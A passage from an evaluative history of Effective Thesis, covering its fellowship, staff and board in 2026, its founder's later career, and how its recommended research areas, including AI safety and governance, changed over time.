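The fellowship brings back part of the first website, where students picked from topics supplied by EA organisations. Janků had moved from topics to broad research directions in 2018, but by Christoph's time the organisation was again collecting specific questions, in a public database. It now offers students both a question and contact with someone who wants the answer.

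Having a mentor helps with two of the problems that made the original list fail. Many of the early topics were too hard for a student, but a partner who expects to spend months on a project has good reason to propose a feasible one. Students also struggled to judge topics in unfamiliar fields, and can now discuss them with someone who knows the field. The work is often applied. For example, one fellow estimated for ALLFED what it would cost different countries to expand their cropland. The economics supervisor who commented on the 2018 review had recommended something similar.

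It also revives the goal of having organisations use the students' results, which Janků had made a lower priority by 2019. Effective Thesis now promises research "that informs real-world decisions". It has not yet given an example of a decision that a fellow's work changed, but the programme is young, and an organisation is more likely to change a decision in response to research it requested.

The choice of projects still depends on which organisations have the time and inclination to offer them, which was also a weakness of the old list. Vetting can remove poor projects, but good ones that nobody proposes will still be missing.

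The fellowship is also now open to recent graduates and people early in their careers, and fellows may do an independent project instead of a thesis. This helps people whose university will not accept the topic or who have already finished their degree. But the founders had wanted to redirect work that students had to do anyway, and an independent project takes extra, usually unpaid hours, which a student with a job may not be able to spare. The lack of pay matters less when the project counts towards a degree, since students do not expect wages for writing a thesis.

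The selection process makes the programme's effect harder to judge, because anyone who passes a test task and two interviews is likely to be able and motivated, and might have found a good project elsewhere. Effective Thesis could learn more about the effect by following the applicants it narrowly turned down, whose test tasks it already has. They would be an imperfect comparison group, but a better one than any in its earlier evaluations.

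Effective Thesis names 45 fellows, some of whom had not yet settled on a project. This is far fewer than the 294 people who applied for coaching in the year to June 2022, but each fellow gets much more help. If most of the value comes from a few students, as Janků believed, giving more help to fewer people could be worthwhile, provided that Effective Thesis can identify those students through its test tasks and interviews.

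### The team and its totals in 2026

Effective Thesis has also recruited volunteer Campus Directors to represent it at their universities and reach more students. The recruitment notice, *Campus Director (Volunteer)*, gives a closing date of 9 September 2025. These volunteers might find students outside the effective altruism movement, which had been difficult in 2022, but a notice on a movement website will mostly attract people who already know of the movement.

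The staff page listed three people earlier in 2026 and six by late November: Tan, Annika Martin (head of operations), Alex Parry (lead of the Accelerator), Ayushmaan Sharma (strategy associate), Nicolas Martino (outreach associate) and Juliane Aspasia Walther (programme associate). Effective Thesis does not say how many are paid or full-time. Martino is an undergraduate and Sharma a master's student, so the six may work far fewer hours in total than the eight employees of 2023 did.

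Four of the six had used the organisation's own services. Martin had its help with her master's thesis, and Parry, Martino and Walther are among the 45 fellows. This is a cheap way to find committed staff who know what students need. It also means that some of the people whose careers Effective Thesis has influenced are, at least for now, working for Effective Thesis itself.

The first board included Janków, Julia Michaels, Sven Herrmann, Renan Araujo, Dewi Erwan and Daniel Hnyk, who had programmed the original website. Janków, Michaels and Herrmann remain. Jérémy Andréoletti, a co-founder of the French organisation EffiSciences, joined while Christoph was director, and Vegard Beyer, a co-founder of Future Matters, joined in 2026.

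Effective Thesis now reports more than 2,000 students supported, more than 500 coached, and over 165 expert advisers. It does not define "supported", and about three-quarters of the 2,000 never had one-to-one coaching. Some may have had substantial help through a fellowship, and others may only have received the newsletter or used the supervisor database. Christoph's appeal, at least a year before the latest count, already gave the coaching total as "over 500". The unchanged figure is consistent with coaching having largely stopped, though rounding could hide some growth.

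The organisation also claims to have reached more than 30 countries, whereas earlier in 2026 it had said that its students' research had been disseminated in more than 30 countries.

These figures count people or places, and do not measure how many students changed topic, finished a thesis or did better work because of the help. Christoph came closest when he said that the coaching and other resources had "influenced" at least 200 theses, but he did not explain what counted as influence. The 2023 job advertisement had called for an impact assessment every six months. There seems to be no later public evaluation on the scale of Janků's 2022 report, so the new programmes have even less evidence behind them than the coaching had.

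### Janków after Effective Thesis

Janků joined the board when he gave up the directorship, and worked as an analyst at the Czech Science Foundation, where he evaluated the effects of grant programmes and helped design new ones. He also began a PhD in the sociology of science at Charles University in Prague, on how to measure researchers' independence and their exploration of new subjects. Both the job and the PhD followed on from his work at Effective Thesis, where he had tried to work out whether help early in a career changes what a researcher goes on to study.

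He has since moved into AI policy. He researches advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and is based in Brno, according to the centre's page *David Janků*. He works on how to design institutions for developing AI in Europe, maps experts' disagreements about AI's risks, and argues for a science of safe AI. The centre's *Advanced AI* page still listed him on the team in June 2026. Effective Thesis's board page still gives his older job title, analyst at the Czech Science Foundation.

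## How the research areas changed, including AI safety and governance

Effective Thesis has steered students towards AI safety since its first year, but always as one subject among several. In 2017 and 2018 the mix of topics was partly accidental, because the website offered whatever EA organisations had supplied, which included too much on wild animal suffering. Janků and Kulveit interviewed two students who had finished their dissertations, and both had worked on AI safety. Those interviews reveal little about the other ten students, but the emphasis on wild animal suffering evidently did not determine what students chose.

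### From topics to research directions

A commenter on the founders' 2018 review proposed that students draw a grid, with promising subjects from their field along one side and EA problems along the other, and look for combinations worth researching. The founders replied that they planned to do this, but that coaches would fill in the grid because coaches knew the research landscape better than students did.

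By early 2019 Janků had put something like this grid on the website. He had stopped promoting single topics and described a few research directions for each discipline, so that a mathematician might learn that biosecurity needed people to model pandemics. He also added a page of research agendas, the documents in which organisations set out the questions they want answered. One philosophy undergraduate found her topic there by reading the agenda of the Global Priorities Institute. The project then introduced her to a researcher at the institute, who commented on her idea. She said she would otherwise have chosen a topic based on which professor was likely to give her the best grade.

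In November 2019, hnykda (2019), probably Daniel Hnyk, the site's programmer, saved a copy of the website's advice for each discipline. For computer scientists, research on making AI systems share human aims was "by far our most recommended path". It came with 18 example topics, such as how a system can explore its surroundings without doing damage and how to stop it from collecting rewards by cheating. AI safety also headed the list for mathematicians, and the advice for physics, economics, law and political science included AI safety, AI governance or both. The advice for biology, medicine, psychology and sociology included no direction devoted to AI. Work on animals, including farming and meat substitutes, appeared under at least nine disciplines.

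On its website, Effective Thesis also advised computer scientists to put learning skills first, since better skills might do more good in the long run than the thesis itself. It suggested that they might have a large impact by taking those skills into biosecurity, global priorities research or the psychology of decision-making. It told law students that the regulation of self-driving cars was important but less recommended, because the market already drove work on it.

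The old topics remained as examples, with some of their bias. Students who wanted a ready-made topic still found most of them in areas where contributors had suggested many. Biosecurity came first in the advice for biologists but had no example theses, while wild animal suffering had 11 and alternative foods (ways to feed people if a catastrophe ruins normal farming) had 14. A researcher on agricultural catastrophes had offered the founders "dozens of ideas" in a comment on their review.

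### What applicants wanted to study, and who benefited most

Effective Thesis knew the interests of 79 of its 173 applicants in 2019. AI safety was the most popular area, just ahead of animal welfare. In 2021 it published the research areas of its applicants and of its 36 best cases, the students it believed it had helped most. It gave only percentages, which the table shows as numbers of students for the best cases.

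| Area | Applicants in 2019 with a known area (79) | Best cases by 2021 (36) | All applicants in 2020 | All applicants by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global priorities research | 12 (15%) | 10 (28%) | 11% | 7% |
| Animal welfare | 15 (19%) | 4 (11%) | 5% | 6% |
| AI governance or policy | 13 (16%) | 5 (14%) | 10% | 6% |
| Technical AI safety | 16 (20%) | no such category | no such category | no such category |
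| "AI safety/governance" | no such category | 1 (3%) | 13% | 9% |
| Biosecurity | 6 or fewer | 3 (8%) | 4% | 3% |
| Institutional decision-making | 6 or fewer | 2 (6%) | 6% | 3% |

The other 11 best cases worked in areas that the evaluation did not list, or had no recorded area.

The two AI categories used in 2021 together contain six best cases, or 17% of the total, compared with 15% of all applicants. On those figures, students interested in AI were about as likely as other applicants to become best cases. AI safety alone was the most popular interest but had only one best case. Much of that difference may come from the labels, because a student who worked on AI governance, or on both governance and safety, could have fit either category.

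However, the figures for all applicants are probably too low. The areas in the table account for only about a third of applicants, and in 2019 the project did not know what more than half of its applicants wanted to study. Staff naturally knew more about the people they had helped most. Among the 79 applicants in 2019 whose area was known, 29 (37%) were interested in AI safety or governance, assuming nobody was counted twice, which is more than double AI's share of the best cases. Whether AI was under-represented among the best cases therefore depends on whether they are compared with all applicants or only with those whose area was known, and neither is a good baseline.

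Global priorities research is over-represented among the best cases by either comparison, possibly because the project had unusually good contacts in the field. Philip Trammell of the Global Priorities Institute was among its most active coaches, and the institute had a published agenda that students could use. But if 15% of the best cases had come from this field, as among the 2019 applicants, there would have been five or six instead of ten. The excess is only four or five people, whom staff chose by judgement. Effective Thesis considered the sample too small for conclusions about students' disciplines, and it is also too small for conclusions about their research areas.

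In 2022 Janků reported a noticeable increase in coaching applicants with a background in computer science, who had made up 6% of applicants in 2020, and a decline in philosophy students from 10%. At least part of the increase was a recovery from a low year, since computer science had been the most common discipline in 2019, at 9.8%. The increase also does not necessarily show a turn towards AI, because computer scientists may want to work on something else. The applicants of 2022 came from almost 50 disciplines.

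### Two students who already wanted to work on AI

One of the best cases was a mathematics master's student who applied for coaching in 2018. He had already chosen a topic in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend, but could not find a supervisor at his university. Effective Thesis introduced him to a coach, who became his supervisor, and he was able to write the thesis he had planned. He also co-authored an alignment paper with the coach's guidance, and by mid-2020 he was applying for PhD programmes to continue in AI safety.

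The project helped this student overcome the lack of a supervisor, which would probably have forced him to write about something else. It did not change his subject, since he was already interested in AI. Without the project's help, he might still have returned to alignment for his PhD, but Janků recorded no estimate of how likely that was. The result also depended on an unusually committed coach, since most coaches gave a student about an hour.

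The student of logic and computer science in the 2022 evaluation was already interested in alignment too. The student held a scholarship awarded to the top 0.5% of students in Germany and had perfect marks so far in their master's degree. The coach suggested the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings ideas from fields such as biology and the social sciences to AI safety. Coaching also encouraged the student by showing that people in the field were supportive. The student rated the career advice and the help with finding opportunities 10 out of 10, and the new contacts 8, and estimated an 80% to 90% chance that they would not have got the same value elsewhere.

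Those estimates are high for someone so well qualified, who would probably have found other openings in alignment eventually. The mathematician's case is more convincing because it is clear what he lacked and who provided it. In both cases Effective Thesis helped a student get further in AI safety, rather than persuading anyone to enter it. It also helped at least one person, the pure mathematician from Sydney, decide against the field in favour of global priorities research.

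### Why the organisation stayed broad

Janků pictured research opportunities as a landscape in which the height of each peak is the good that a piece of research could do. The highest peaks are hard to see from a distance, so someone comparing whole fields will miss many of them. Researchers who have spent years in one part of the landscape know it better. He therefore wanted coaches from many fields, and thought PhD students were often well placed to spot good topics and explain them to younger students.

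He gave further reasons in 2020. As far as he knew, nobody else coordinated research on EA problems for students from all disciplines. He also thought students in unusual subjects could be useful later. If the Global Priorities Institute, which employed philosophers and economists, added another discipline, a few people in that field would already have started working on EA problems. And a wider range of disciplines would help the movement explore new ways of doing good.

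Effective Thesis later chose theses on a wide range of topics as success stories. Three are about AI. Stephen Casper studied attacks on systems trained by trial and error, Lara Lawniczak asked whether there are universal values that researchers could align AI to, and Brandon Perry wrote about international AI governance. Others cover Chinese consumers' interest in cultured meat, shopkeepers and drug-resistant infections in Accra, and how reducing poverty affects wild animals.

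Covering many fields is hard for a small team, which needs a suitable coach for each one. One reader doubted in 2019 that this was possible, though the early results exceeded that reader's expectations. A bigger concern is that the problems may differ greatly in importance. If one matters far more than the rest, an organisation that spreads its help evenly gives up much of the good it could do. Janků's case for exploration is strongest if people are still quite uncertain about which problem that is, or if most students' skills suit only some of the problems. For example, a sociologist who would make a poor AI researcher might do very good work on animal welfare.

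### Why it avoided the effective altruism label

Effective Thesis wanted more researchers to work on the priorities of effective altruism (EA), but in 2021 it was deliberately avoiding explicit EA labels. The team worried that poor theses might damage the movement's reputation. It also took seriously the view that EA should grow more slowly, and that spreading its ideas in a simplified or distorted form does harm. It preferred to give students detailed material and introduce them to mentors who could discuss the ideas properly.

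This also suited the goal of reaching people outside the movement. A commenter on Janků's report about 2019 pointed out that a student with only a vague wish to have an impact might ignore a university EA group but use a free thesis service, and come to EA through it. By 2021 there was little sign of this among the best cases, none of whom had been new to the movement. Leaving out the label also has a drawback, because the research directions are chosen using EA's views about which problems matter, and students who do not know this are less able to question the choice.

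On its current site, Effective Thesis still describes its mission as progress on "the world's most pressing problems", without naming effective altruism, but it advertises its programmes on the movement's forum.

### The areas in 2025 and 2026

During Christoph's time as director, Effective Thesis built databases of research questions on AI safety, biosecurity, and global health and wellbeing, and sent students to a separate site for questions on animal welfare, according to its *Thesis Questions* page. The same four areas appear on its 2026 home page, *Make your thesis matter*. The full list of recommendations, in *Explore our recommended research directions by theme*, is much longer and includes the sentience of black soldier flies, volcanic eruptions, and the governance of space.

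| What Effective Thesis lists | Total | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| Featured research areas, 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| Headings in the full list of directions | 13 | 1 |
| Example research areas in a diagram on the site | 7 | 2 |
| Profiles of experts who advise students | 29 | 8 |
| Fellowship projects, mid-2025 | 6 | 3 |

AI's share thus ranges from 8% to 50%, depending on what one counts. The 8% means little, because the full list puts all AI safety and policy under one heading but divides work on animals among three. The expert profiles are also a rough guide. Effective Thesis shows only 29 of its more than 165 advisers. Of the eight who mention AI safety or governance, only Casper and Vanessa Kosoy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) work mainly on technical alignment. Another is an expert in gender, climate migration and peace who offers help with AI policy among other things.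 Some profiles are old, and one still lists a biosecurity researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

The fellowship projects are the best evidence of what students could work on. In 2025 Effective Thesis offered six, three of them on AI (Effective Thesis, 2025). The AI projects had mentors from MIRI, the Institute for Progress and Uppsala University, and covered risks at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, the geopolitics of AI, and the regulation of AI chips. Two others were for new charities working against violence in East Africa and Colombia, and the last was on evaluating research. All three AI projects concerned governance rather than technical work, but six projects are too few to establish a trend.

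For 2026, Effective Thesis advertised projects in global health and development, animal welfare, mental health and AI safety. Of the 21 current fellows it listed, two studied mathematics, most of the others studied health, philosophy or the social sciences, and none gave computer science as their degree. The programme therefore probably includes little technical AI research, though students of economics or international relations may well work on AI governance.

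Students can still look for technical help through the mentoring service. Durham AI Safety, a student group, tells its members in *AI Safety Project Support* that Effective Thesis can put them in touch with a working alignment researcher.

AI is more prominent on the board than in the programmes. Sven Herrmann works on AI governance at The Future Society, Jérémy Andréoletti does so at the GPAI Policy Lab, and Janků has also moved into the field, so at least three of the five board members now work on AI policy. The programmes still cover a wider range of topics. For the autumn 2026 Accelerator, Effective Thesis invited students to explore AI safety, animal welfare, biosecurity, global health "and other important global challenges".
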